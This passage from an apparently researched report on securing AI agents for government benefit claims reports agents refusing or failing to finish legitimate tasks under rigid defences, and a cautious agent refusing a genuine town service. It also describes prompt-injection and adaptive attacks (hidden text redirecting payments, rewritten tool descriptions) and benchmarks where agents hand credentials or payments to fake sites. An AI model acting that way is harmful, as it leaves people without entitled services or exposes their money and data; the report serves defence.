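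At this point prompt injection gives the landlord little that he couldn't get by printing a false figure in the agreement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about an agent that searches for invoices. A malicious file can cause the reader to misclassify it as an invoice, but the attacker could have supplied a fake invoice instead. The remaining risk is document fraud, which benefits agencies already have to deal with.

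The agency can compare the rent figure in the file with sources the landlord doesn't control. The easiest check is to have Ana type in her rent before the agent shows her that figure. If she and the landlord are working together, the agency needs other evidence, such as earlier claims for the same address, typical local rents or her bank statements. If the figures don't match, the agency should have an official review the claim rather than refuse it automatically, because rents change and some agreements include bills.

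False dates and names need similar checks, and so do explanations. If Ana asks what a clause means, the quarantined model has to answer in ordinary sentences, and hidden text could make it tell her to send a deposit to the account ending 7730. CaMeL and Progent are not designed to stop attacks that only change text. One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs for a chatbot about medicines partly addresses this problem by showing the relevant passage from the original leaflet instead of a free answer. The benefits agent could display the clause as it appears on the page, beside any explanation, and keep payment instructions out of the chat.

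### What happened when attackers adapted

Most of the results above come from tests with fixed attacks, which made many filters look far stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues, at the security company LaunchSafe, published a small adaptive test of Progent in June 2026. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the study three times. Their adaptive attack tried to get the model writing Progent's rules to permit the malicious action by describing it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

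| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack was less effective than the standard one on average, possibly because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. With Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks overall and needed about 15 times as many model calls. But it completed about 32% of banking tasks, the closest of the three task types to filling in a benefit form, with or without Progent.

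This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers tested one defence against one handwritten attack on a weak model, and their company builds security tools on the same principle. They did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions, as a forged rent would. Fixed rules should be harder to defeat than a classifier, because an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, rather than just wording that the classifier misses. Nobody has yet tested these systems as severely as Nasr and colleagues tested filters and model training.

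### Limits based on accumulated risk

In *RATION* (October 2026), Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, proposed a more flexible approach that combines strict limits with warning thresholds. Before a task starts, a model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum payment, and software blocks any action that breaks them. The software also counts the agent's total tool calls, tool calls that change something, and tokens, and sets a warning threshold for each at the 95th percentile of normal past runs of similar tasks. If the agent crosses a threshold, the software holds the next action and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by 50%.

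Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences. In this selection from their results, each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 86.0% | 53.7% / 68.3% | 38.7% / 80.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 28.4% / 68.7% |
| Progent | 7.1% / 80.9% | 2.2% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 77.1% |
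| RATION | 0.0% / 83.6% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 16.5% / 80.4% |

AgentDyn contains open-ended tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL was secure on these tasks but completed none of them. DTap covers 14 kinds of work and uses attacks devised by another AI agent. RATION did best against these attacks, but no defence in the table did well.

RATION was less secure against attackers who knew how it worked. In DTap's telecoms tests, the original attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time, while two automated adaptive attacks succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time. Most of the successful adaptive attacks had altered the descriptions of what the agent's tools do. When the researchers restored the genuine descriptions before each run, both adaptive attacks' success rates fell to 1.2%. A government agent should use only tool descriptions that the agency has written and locked.

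RATION's strict limits protect Ana's payment account better than its thresholds do, because entering a wrong account takes as many tool calls as entering the right one. The strict limits also accounted for most of the reduction in attack success in the telecoms tests, lowering it from 42.3% to 14.7% on their own. Thresholds would help more against an attack that makes the agent open dozens of records. Some honest applicants with unusually complicated claims would also cross them, so crossing a threshold should prompt a check rather than end the application.

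### Whether these designs make agents too rigid

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from tasks where the agent must act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not support such tasks. On their benchmark, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed to below 30%, partly by refusing early. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn and FIDES's losses on banking tasks fit the same pattern.

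An agent needs much less freedom to complete a housing benefit claim than to complete the tasks in open-ended benchmarks. The agency decides the fields, the acceptable values and the order of the steps before Ana signs in, as it would for an ordinary web form. The agent has to take a rent figure from her agreement, but the agreement's contents never need to determine its next action. The low scores on open-ended benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a restricted agent would complete this form. An agency would have to measure that on real applications.

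Documents that don't fit the form are harder to handle. Ana's rent might be weekly, cover only her share of a flat or include heating. If the quarantined model must always return one monthly figure, it may guess. The format therefore needs fields for the payment period and what the rent covers. It also needs an option for "the document does not make this clear", which sends the question to Ana or an official. If the agent has to follow a letter from the housing office, it can fetch the letter from the agency's own system, where its origin is certain, instead of trusting an uploaded copy.

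The agency has to do more work with this approach, since it must define a format for every type of document and update it when the rules change. The agent can still help with the parts of the task that are hard to do through a form. It can talk to Ana about which benefit she needs before it opens any document, and the quarantined model can find a clause for her in a long agreement.

The designs are much harder to apply to a commercial assistant that operates Ana's browser. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that precise permission rules suit agents with defined tools, but not agents that control browsers, computers or phones. A click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. The agency also cannot make another company separate the model that plans actions from the model that reads documents. The agency can still make the benefit system accept only the verified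 account in Ana's profile. The assistant could then still misread her agreement, but it could not redirect the payment by filling in the claim form.

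## Recognising and blocking fraudulent government sites

The safeguards described so far belong to the official portal or to the agent connected to it, so they don't protect an applicant who never reaches the portal. Suppose the genuine benefits portal is at `benefits.gov.example`, and only public bodies can register names under `gov.example`. An attacker registers `benefits-gov.example`, copies the portal's pages and adds a chatbot that offers to complete the claim. Ana clicks the attacker's advertisement at the top of her search results, gives the chatbot her tenancy agreement and bank details, and receives a reference number for a claim that doesn't exist. The attacker can now try to open a real claim in her name, with payments to the account ending 7730.

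### How people and agents reach a false portal

Fraudulent government sites commonly reach people through search results. Whittaker (2026), in *Phony visa application and passport sites face U.S. government crackdown*, described sites that look like government portals and promise faster passports and visas. They attract travellers through deceptive search results, take their money and personal details, and deliver a poor version of a service the government already offers. The sites that do deliver something are harder to classify than pages that only steal data. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) sued the operators of a government impersonation scheme over deceptive advertisements, misleading promises and fake reviews. The State Department had already warned Americans in July about unofficial sites that offer to renew passports, according to Vanguard News' *'Avoid scams':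 US warns travelers, lists common tricks fraudsters use* (2026).

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced the top sponsored Google result for a television on wheels. After about a second, the advertised page redirected to a different domain, where a shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI showed fake trust seals and false low-stock warnings. The real ALDI doesn't sell that product. Checking only the advertised address could miss the page where the customer ends up, and an agent searching on Ana's behalf gets the same advertisements as she does.

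Fraudsters also use messages to send people to fake government sites. In August 2026, about 900 people reported an email to the UK tax authority, HMRC, that promised an unclaimed tax refund. 4ni's *HMRC Warns Of Self Assessment Scams* (2026) reports that the email's attachment led to a fake GOV.UK page, which asked victims to confirm their identity and payment details. HMRC never announces refunds by email, text or phone, so anyone who receives such a message can ignore it without having to judge whether the page is genuine.

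A language model can also supply the wrong address. In 2025, researchers at the internet security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 well-known brands. It gave 131 hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies a site. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, 34% of them, though plausible, did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered, parked or inactive, so an attacker could have taken them over, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It also describes a different failure, in which the AI search service Perplexity found an existing phishing page and gave it as the first source for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo.

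Models also reproduce addresses that are already known to be malicious. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found 2,029 malicious domains that all four models it tested had produced, probably because their training data overlapped.

Netcraft tested company brands on a model that is now old, so its 34% figure is not an estimate for a current assistant answering a question about housing benefit. Invented addresses are also less dangerous under a restricted government domain, because outsiders cannot register them. If a model makes up `renthelp.gov.example`, the link fails. A government assistant can avoid the problem altogether if ordinary software inserts links from a checked list and the model never writes an address.

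An attacker can also copy the assistant itself, as an app, a chatbot on a false page or an account in a messaging service. Using a commercial language model and the government's published guidance, the copy could answer most of Ana's questions correctly, which would make her more willing to give it her bank details. Inside an app, she has no web address to check. South Korea's assistant runs in Naver and KakaoTalk, so its users depend on those companies to mark the official account and remove imitations. HMRC's warning describes a false GOV.UK page, but neither it nor the American warnings mention a fake copy of GOV.UK Chat, America.gov or Ukraine's Diia.AI.

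### What the official counts cover

The largest official figures for government impersonation mostly cover telephone fraud. Complaints rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to the FBI's annual report (cited in MeriTalk, 2026). The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026. Most of those victims received a call threatening them with arrest.

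Only 496 complaints concerned a passport, driving licence or professional licence that was supposedly about to expire, the pretext closest to a false application site. Those victims lost a little over $348,000, or about $700 each, compared with about $26,000 per complaint overall. The count probably understates the problem, because someone who overpays a false passport site may never realise that it was unofficial. Even so, the $1.6 billion figure does not measure the cost of fraudulent government sites.

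In the year to 31 October 2026, HMRC removed 8,713 fraudulent sites, about 24 a day, and received 48,119 reports of people posing as HMRC. The FTC has taken down 19 websites impersonating it since its rule against impersonation took effect in 2024, according to Newsroom America (2026). The two counts don't measure which country has more fraudulent sites, because impersonating a tax authority that pays refunds is more profitable than impersonating a consumer agency, and an agency that searches harder finds more sites.

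### Whether agents notice a false site

The first widely reported trials of agents on scam sites were demonstrations. In 2025, the security company Guardio tested AI browsers, which click and type for their users, on a fake Walmart shop and a real phishing page imitating Wells Fargo. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reported that safety checks were missing or inconsistent, and that the browsers handled these pages without giving the user a chance to step in. CTech reported that Guardio ran the shopping test several times, and that the browser Comet sometimes completed the purchase and sometimes refused or asked the user to finish.

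*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often this happens. It used sign-in pages for 15 fictional services, including government ones, and gave agents invented passwords and personal records. In one setting, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In the other, the agent sorted an inbox that contained one phishing message, and nobody had asked it to sign in anywhere. Each false page had one clue, such as a misspelt domain or a certificate warning, and a genuine counterpart. A leak counted only if the agent submitted data. The figures are percentages, and "not completed" is the share of genuine requests for which the agent submitted nothing.

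| Model | Asked to sign in: leaked | Asked to sign in: not completed | Sorting inbox: leaked | Sorting inbox: not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |

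A seventh model, the small and older Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in 76.7% of the sign-in tasks.

Some of these leaks went to a page with the correct hostname but no encryption, which Ahmed and colleagues also counted as an unauthorised destination. Sending data to such a page is dangerous on a hostile network, but the page is not a fake portal. Opus 4.8 submitted data in 90.6% of the cases with an unencrypted page, compared with 9.4% of those with a misspelt domain. Excluding the unencrypted pages would lower its overall leak rate in the sign-in tasks from 31.2% to about 23%.

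Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, along with 53 legitimate ones, and asked agents to do ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Agents running on six 2026 models completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, although it had leaked data in half of the sign-in tasks in CredLeakBench.

The results probably differ because the clues were in different places. Wu and colleagues put evidence of the fraud on every scam site before the last step, such as a rental deposit that did not count towards the rent. The agents mostly relied on page content like this. Hiding the web address from them made little difference, and only 3.2% of the responses that detected a scam cited the address alone. In CredLeakBench, the page usually looked normal and the clue was in the address or the connection. A careful copy of the benefits portal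 would also look normal, because it asks for exactly the information the real one needs. ScamWorld's low rates would therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would treat the page Ana found.

*ScamWorld* provides some evidence that current models are more careful with passwords than Guardio's browsers were, though the tests are too different to compare directly. Its agents went ahead on about 7% of the credential phishing sites, but in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment. That makes a site charging a false passport fee a greater threat to people who use these agents than one that asks for a password. In 45% of the runs where an agent completed the harmful step, it had already mentioned a specific risk, often before concluding that the user's request covered the charge. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026.

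Deceptive wording can also make agents perform worse. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) added social engineering, which presents a harmful action as a sensible step towards the user's goal, to 104 test pages based on 26 real websites. The attacks succeeded in more than 70% of runs, excluding those in which the agent couldn't handle the page. An agent may also have access to more personal data than its user would think to type. One task in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives an agent access to a file of tax details and sends it to a fake refund site that impersonates the US tax authority. The attack succeeds if the agent enters the Social Security number and bank account details from the file.

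Simple instructions help agents avoid fraudulent sites. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams. Across three models, deception fell by 24 percentage points and completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 points. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official domain and told it to compare the site's domain with it, the model's leak rate in the sign-in tasks fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it also completed more of the genuine requests. But refusing the false page still leaves Ana without a claim. In a further test, agents received a phishing message about a real task and had the genuine address elsewhere in their records. They used the genuine address to sign in safely in at most 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but never signed in that way.

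### Reading a government address

People and software can identify a government site more reliably by its restricted domain than by its appearance. Only verified US government bodies can hold a .gov name, and the United Kingdom has a similar rule for gov.uk. An outsider can buy `benefits-gov.example` within minutes but cannot register a name under a restricted domain such as `gov.example`.

The protection works only for someone who reads the address correctly. A hostname gets more specific from right to left, so the owner's name is at the right-hand end, just before the first single slash.

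| Address | Who controls the page |
|---|---|
| `benefits.gov.example/apply` | The government |
| `benefits-gov.example` | Whoever registered it, because a hyphen does not separate names as a dot does |
| `benefits.gov.example.claims.test` | The owner of `claims.test` |
| `claims.test/benefits.gov.example` | The owner of `claims.test`, because the rest is only the name of a page |
| `benefits.gov.example@claims.test` | The owner of `claims.test`, because the text before the @ is a user name |
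| `benefits.gοv.example` | Whoever registered the name with a Greek letter in place of the "o" |

Ana would have to notice one hyphen, perhaps on a phone that shows only part of the address. Models are also unreliable at recognising malicious addresses. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 61,845 malicious addresses, disguised through their subdomains, page names and parameters, and found high attack success rates. *ClaimMirage* (2026) examines domain names that include words such as "official" or "not-phishing". These words are not evidence that a site is genuine, because whoever registers the name chooses them.

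Ordinary code can apply the rule exactly. Once it has extracted the hostname *h*, it accepts the site for an official domain *d* only if

*h* = *d*, or *h* ends with "." + *d*

The dot matters. A careless check for names that end in `gov.example` would accept the attacker's `benefits-gov.example`.

This check would have prevented Ana's case if something had run it before she typed. It cannot identify every genuine service, because many towns and counties use ordinary commercial addresses. It also treats everything under the government domain as equally trustworthy, including pages that nobody maintains.

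### Why a padlock proves little

Web browsers have long used a padlock to mark an encrypted connection. To get the certificate behind it, a site's owner has to show a certificate authority that he controls the domain, usually by placing a file on the site or adding a record to the domain's settings. The process is automatic and often free. The attacker controls `benefits-gov.example`, so he can get a valid certificate for it, and Ana will then have an encrypted connection to his site.

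A valid https connection does not prove that a site is official, though official advice can suggest that it does. A banner on the FTC's website says that https "ensures that you are connecting to the official website", which is true for someone who has typed the FTC's address correctly. But a copy of the page on another domain could display the same banner over an equally valid connection.

Some certificates include a verified organisation name, but browsers no longer display it prominently and few people look for it. A missing or invalid certificate is a better signal than a valid one, since an official portal should never ask for bank details without encryption. Software can refuse to send data to a site without a valid certificate.

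### Official lists and direct connections

A government could publish a list of its services that software can read. Each entry would give the service's name, its exact hostname, the body responsible and the kinds of data it may request. The government would sign the list with a private key, and Ana's browser or agent would check it in three steps:

1. It verifies the signature with the government's public key, which came with the software.
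2. It checks that the list has not expired and is no older than the last one it received, so nobody can pass off an outdated copy.
3. It looks for the exact hostname that is requesting her data.

`benefits-gov.example` isn't on the list, so the software could warn Ana and offer the listed address of the housing benefit service. Providing the address would also help with the recovery problem in CredLeakBench, where GPT-5-mini signed in at the genuine site in 38.1% of cases when it had the full address, but in 17.3% when an old email gave it only the domain. The list has to be complete, because people will learn to ignore the warning if many genuine services are missing. It also protects only people whose software uses it.

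The government's own agent does not need to search the web for the portal. Its tool can call the benefit system directly at an address that developers have fixed in the configuration, and the software checks the system's certificate on every connection. Search results, advertisements and copied pages then cannot change where Ana's data goes. This is the strongest of these controls, but it covers only services with a programming interface, and older systems may offer only web pages. It also protects Ana only if she has reached the genuine agent.

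### Enforcing a permitted-site list outside the model

If an agent has to browse, the agency can limit it to a list of permitted sites. A separate program that handles all the agent's network traffic should enforce the list. For each request, the program extracts the hostname, compares it with the list and requires a valid certificate. It repeats the check after every redirect, which matters for advertisements like the one for the false ALDI shop. It blocks any request that fails, and the model cannot override the block.

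Telling the model to follow the list of official domains is much weaker than enforcing the list in ordinary code, which can check both the hostname and the encryption in a few lines. Ahmed and colleagues found that models told to check the official domain often compared the hostname correctly but ignored the missing encryption.

A housing benefit agent might need access to three or four hostnames. The list of permitted sites should name each one, because allowing all of `gov.example` would include sites where members of the public can post text or files. Someone also has to maintain the list, because if a service moves to a new address, the agent can't reach it until the list is updated.

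A general assistant in Ana's browser needs access to more than four sites. The browser can instead keep separate permissions for reading a page and for acting on it. While working on Ana's claim, the assistant could read guidance from many sites but fill in forms only on the benefits portal. The browser would also have to keep her details out of the web addresses that the assistant opens.

Security then depends on how a site gets permission for actions. If the model chooses, it may pick `benefits-gov.example` because that was the top search result. If the browser asks Ana, she sees a name that looks right and agrees. For government tasks, the browser could instead use the signed list to decide, and require Ana to go through a slower, clearly worded step to override it.

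### Registered requests for wallet data

The European Union's digital identity wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets its owner share selected details from them. Member states must offer one by the end of 2026. EU law requires organisations that want data from the wallet to register in their own member state and declare what they intend to request. When an organisation requests data, it must identify itself to the wallet, which can then show the owner who is asking and for what.

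If Ana lived in the EU and the copied portal requested her identity data through the wallet, the portal would lack a certificate in the benefits agency's name. The attacker would have to either register himself, which leaves a trail, or avoid using the wallet. He could easily avoid it by displaying a message that the wallet is temporarily unavailable and asking Ana to photograph her identity card instead.

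The attacker could also relay a genuine sign-in request. He opens the official portal on his own computer, copies the code it displays for wallet users, and shows it on his fraudulent page. When Ana scans the code with her phone, her wallet correctly names the benefits agency. If she approves the request, the attacker is signed in to the official portal as her. Tying the request to the browser on the same device prevents this, but people who use a wallet on their phone to sign in on a computer need a separate check that the phone and computer are near each other.

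Registration identifies an organisation and limits what it may ask for, but it doesn't show that the organisation is honest or good value. A business that charges Ana for a free application could still register legally.

### Finding and removing false sites

An agency can find fraudulent copies of its site before victims report them. Certificate authorities record new certificates in public logs, which software can search for names that resemble the agency's own. A name such as `benefits-gov.example` might appear there before anyone visits the site. The agency can also watch advertisements for its services, look for copies of its pages and monitor app stores. When it finds a false site, it sends evidence to the hosting company and the domain registrar, and asks browser makers to block the address.

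Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports 1.2 million takedowns in a year for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, with more than half of phishing addresses removed within an hour. These are the contractor's own figures, and the total includes fake shops and compromised servers as well as copies of government sites. HSToday's summary of the centre's 2025 review gives the same total, but for phishing campaigns. According to Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026), people have forwarded 55.7 million suspicious emails to the centre's reporting service since 2020, which led to the removal of 250,000 scams across 443,000 malicious websites.

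An hour is fast, but an attacker who has paid for the top search result can collect many sets of bank details in that time. The average also leaves out the slower half of takedowns, some of which probably involve hosting companies that don't answer complaints. Browser blocklists fill only part of the gap. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average of 4.5 days. Takedown shortens the life of each copy and raises the attacker's costs, but it would help Ana only if someone had found this copy before she did.

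### A hijacked government subdomain

Suppose the agency once ran a campaign site at `rent-help.gov.example`, hosted by a cloud company. When the campaign ended, the agency cancelled the hosting but left the DNS record that points the name to that company. An attacker opens an account there, claims the abandoned space, and puts a copy of the portal in it. The copy now has a genuine government address, and the attacker can get a valid certificate for it.

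If an attacker controls the campaign's hostname under `gov.example`, Ana could read the address correctly and still be deceived. A permitted-site list that covers all of `gov.example` would not block the page. If the portal set her session cookie for the whole government domain, her browser would also send it to the attacker. A list of exact hostnames would block the page, provided that someone had removed the campaign from the list. The government agent's direct connection to the benefit system would still work. The wallet would not accept the page as the benefits agency, because controlling the hostname doesn't give the attacker the agency's private key.

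The agency can prevent this by deleting the record before it gives up the space and by keeping an inventory of every name it has created. The attacker needs a new certificate, so the public logs can also reveal him. Removal is quick in this case because the government controls the domain and can delete the name itself.

### A genuine service outside the government domain

Ana's town might run its own rent support scheme through a contractor on a commercial domain. An agent could not use the domain rule to distinguish this site from a fraudulent one, and a strict permitted-site list would block the genuine site. A cautious agent might refuse to help Ana, leaving her without support she is entitled to.

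Moving the service to a government domain is the best solution. Small authorities can do this; Tetbury Town Council's website, for example, has a gov.uk address. Until then, the town should link to the scheme from a government page and have its exact hostname added to the signed list, with the town named as the responsible body. An address missing from the list is unverified, but not necessarily fraudulent. The agent should tell Ana this and give her the town's telephone number from an official page. It should not send her documents to the site until the address is verified.

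Advice to trust only the government domain becomes hard to follow if exceptions mean that people regularly find real services at commercial addresses. A contractor's domain may also expire after the contract ends, and then anyone can register it and receive visitors from existing links. Each exception on the list therefore needs an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing it.

### Commercial agents on false sites

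If Ana uses a commercial assistant, the government cannot install a permitted-site list in it. The official portal cannot intervene when the assistant visits a fraudulent site, because the portal never receives a request. The company that makes the assistant decides whether it checks addresses, warns Ana or stops. Customers will notice each time the assistant blocks a legitimate site, but they may not find out about a successful fraud for weeks, so the company has some reason to set the checks too loosely.

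The government can make the safe route easier to build by publishing the signed list and offering direct connections to registered agents. It can require those agents to use both as a condition of receiving delegated tokens. It can also test popular assistants on copies of its own portal, which would measure the risk better than tests on fake shops. An assistant that ignores these measures could still open a fraudulent site such as `benefits-gov.example` and fill in the form for the user.

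Once the attacker has Ana's documents and bank details, and perhaps her password, the official portal has to stop him. He has to use this information there before any benefit money can reach the account ending 7730. Even if Ana signs in with a passkey, he may get in through account recovery or a session she has left open.

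## Asking for proof of identity again before submission

Ana signs in to the official portal at 09:58 on a library computer, using the passkey on her phone. This proves only that she is there at that moment. The agent drafts her claim, and she leaves without signing out. The next person to use the computer can carry on as Ana, and an attacker who has copied her session cookie can do the same from another computer. Even if she had stayed, hidden text in the tenancy agreement might have led the agent to submit the claim before she had checked it.

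### Why a time limit is not enough

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of the 2025 guidelines, describes two timers. One limits the session's total length, and the other ends the session after a period of inactivity.

| Level | Whole session | Without activity |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days (recommended) | No limit required |
| AAL2 | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| AAL3 | 12 hours (compulsory) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

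Every service must set an overall time limit on sessions, but NIST requires a specific maximum only at AAL3. The AAL2 limits used to be stricter. An earlier version of NIST's guidance, which appears in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required users to authenticate again after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes without activity.

At AAL2, the stranger in the library has up to an hour to take over Ana's open session. After that, his clicks keep resetting the inactivity timer, so he could use the session for the rest of the day. If the portal also counts the agent's requests as activity, a long task could keep the session open after Ana has gone. The portal should therefore count only Ana's actions, not the agent's.

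Shorter session limits would reduce these risks but not remove them, because an attacker needs only a minute to submit a claim. Shorter limits also mean more frequent prompts, and NIST's *Session Management* warns that people who must keep presenting credentials look for workarounds.

A shared sign-in service can also undo a short session limit. Suppose the housing benefit portal ends sessions after 15 minutes and relies on GOV.UK One Login, the UK government's sign-in service, whose own session lasts an hour from the user's last contact with it. If the user returns to the portal within that hour, One Login signs them back in without asking for anything, according to *Managing your users’ sessions*, its guidance for government services. One Login's cookie also remains after the user closes the browser or switches off the device, and the guidance warns about shared family laptops. Sessions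 on GovSSO, Estonia's state sign-in service, expire sooner, after 15 minutes without requests, according to its *Technical specification*.

The agent's access token doesn't show that Ana is present either. NIST forbids services from treating a token alone as evidence that the user is present, because tokens can keep working long after the user has left. Newer methods can tie a session to one device, but that doesn't help with the library computer, because the next person to use it would be on the same device as Ana.

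### The step-up exchange

The benefit system needs a way to refuse a submission and tell the agent's software what proof is missing. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define one. Their document is an IETF standard, also known as RFC 9470. For Ana's claim, the exchange would go like this:

1. At 10:40 the agent's software asks the benefit system to submit the claim, using the token that lets it draft.
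2. The benefit system refuses. Its reply states how strong and how recent Ana's authentication must be.
3. The software sends Ana's browser to the authorisation server with those requirements.
4. Ana authenticates there at 10:41 with her passkey, and the server issues a new token that lasts five minutes.
5. The software repeats its request with the new token.
6. The benefit system checks the token and accepts the claim.

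The refusal in step 2 could carry these values:

```
error      = insufficient_user_authentication
acr_values = passkey
max_age    = 300
scope      = claim:submit
```

`acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of authentication, and `max_age` is the maximum number of seconds allowed since Ana last responded to a sign-in prompt. The label "passkey" is invented for this example. The standard has no universal ranking of methods, so the benefit system and the authorisation server have to agree on what each label means.

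The screen in step 4 belongs to the sign-in service. The government's agent should have no tool that can read or click on it, so an instruction in a document cannot make the agent complete the check. A commercial assistant that operates Ana's browser may be able to see the page, and it could enter a code if it can read her email or messages. It cannot supply her fingerprint, and it can enter her phone's PIN only if she has shared it. The benefit system should therefore require Ana to unlock a device.

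The new token has two fields not described earlier. The server records the time of Ana's authentication in `auth_time` and its type in `acr`.

| Field | Drafting token | Submission token |
|---|---|---|
| sub | user-58213 | user-58213 |
| scope | claim:draft | claim:submit |
| auth_time | 09:58 | 10:41 |
| acr | passkey | passkey |
| iat, exp | 10:30, 10:45 | 10:41, 10:46 |
| jti | 9f27c8 | b61e04 |

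The benefit system compares the current time *t* with the time of authentication and accepts the request only if

*t* − auth_time ≤ max_age

At 10:40 the difference was 42 minutes, or 2,520 seconds, so the request failed. At 10:42 it was 60 seconds. The software had renewed the drafting token twice by 10:40, but Bertocci and Campbell explain that renewing a token does not change `auth_time`. If it did, the agent could make an old sign-in look new without Ana signing in again. The time is counted from when she finishes authenticating, so if she takes ten minutes to find her phone, those minutes don't count against her.

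The benefit system has to check `auth_time`, the time Ana last signed in, itself instead of assuming that the sign-in service asked her to sign in again. An older way to demand a new sign-in is to put `prompt=login` in the request that passes through the browser. Auth0, which makes sign-in software, points out that someone could tamper with that request, but that a service that sets a maximum age for the sign-in receives `auth_time` and can check whether the sign-in was recent enough.

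An attacker who shares Ana's session might try to submit a different claim in the five minutes after her check. The benefit system can prevent this by accepting each submission token only once, and only for the claim that prompted the check. The agent's software should return to the drafting token for everything else.

Bertocci and Campbell let each service decide when to ask and which methods to accept. A service could, for example, require a security key that Ana doesn't own. If she can't meet the requirement, the authorisation server should return an error, because the service would reject another inadequate token and ask her again. Bertocci and Campbell also warn that a malicious service could use challenges to trigger prompts, and that a demand for unusually strong authentication may reveal which users are worth attacking.

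The exchange shows that Ana was present, but not which rent figure or account number she meant to approve. That requires transaction binding.

### When to ask

The benefit system should decide whether an action needs another check, using fixed rules that neither the model nor its documents can change. For housing benefit, the rules could be:

| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Ask a general question | None |
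| Read a record or draft a claim | Multi-factor sign-in |
| Submit a claim | Passkey within the last five minutes |
| Change where money goes | Passkey, a notice to existing contact details and a seven-day delay |
| Change the payment account after account recovery | Identity proofing again, in person if necessary, and the same delay |

Requiring people to sign in for general questions would collect identities for no benefit and discourage some people from asking. For personal records, NIST requires US federal agencies to use at least AAL2. One extra check at submission should be tolerable because Ana makes the claim only once. If she had to approve a prompt for every field, she would learn to approve them without reading.

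A delay helps when a caller persuades Ana to change her account to the one ending 7730. Authentication can't prevent this, because her passkey will work and the `auth_time` field will be correct. During the seven-day delay, the agency keeps paying the account ending 4821 and notifies her through a channel the caller doesn't control. The notice must make it easy to cancel the change.

Seven days is only an example, and any delay can hurt honest people. Ana may have closed her old account or be leaving a violent partner who controls it. An official therefore needs the power to suspend payments to the old account and approve the new one early, after checking her identity. A first claim has no earlier account to pay in the meantime, so the agency should send its notice when it receives the claim and allow time for a reply before the first payment.

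### How national services handle riskier actions

National sign-in services differ in what they let an agency require of users. Singpass is Singapore's national digital identity, and Diia.Signature is the electronic signature in Ukraine's Diia app.

| Service | Ordinary access | Check for a riskier action |
|---|---|---|
| Login.gov | Password and a second factor, with remembered devices allowed | A new second factor, phishing-resistant if the agency asks |
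| GOV.UK One Login | Password and security code | Another interactive sign-in |
| Singpass | Two factors | Face verification as a third |
| Estonia's Mobile-ID | PIN1 | PIN2 |
| Diia.Signature | Photo check and five-digit code | The same photo check and code |
| South Korea's AI National Secretary | One authentication | None described for certificates |

Login.gov can meet the strength requirement for submission but offers less control over timing. Its developer page *Authorization* says that, by default, users must present a separate second factor at least every 30 days, so a remembered device can replace it in between. An agency can request that users always present a second factor, and can require a phishing-resistant one. The page lists no request field for the maximum age of an authentication, so an agency that wants a five-minute rule would need another way to confirm when the user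 authenticated.

GOV.UK One Login supports a forced sign-in, but only through a request that the service has signed. The signature protects against the tampering that Auth0 describes. After too many wrong answers, One Login signs the user out and reports an error. The service must also end its own session. This would stop the stranger in the library from guessing again while keeping Ana's claim open.

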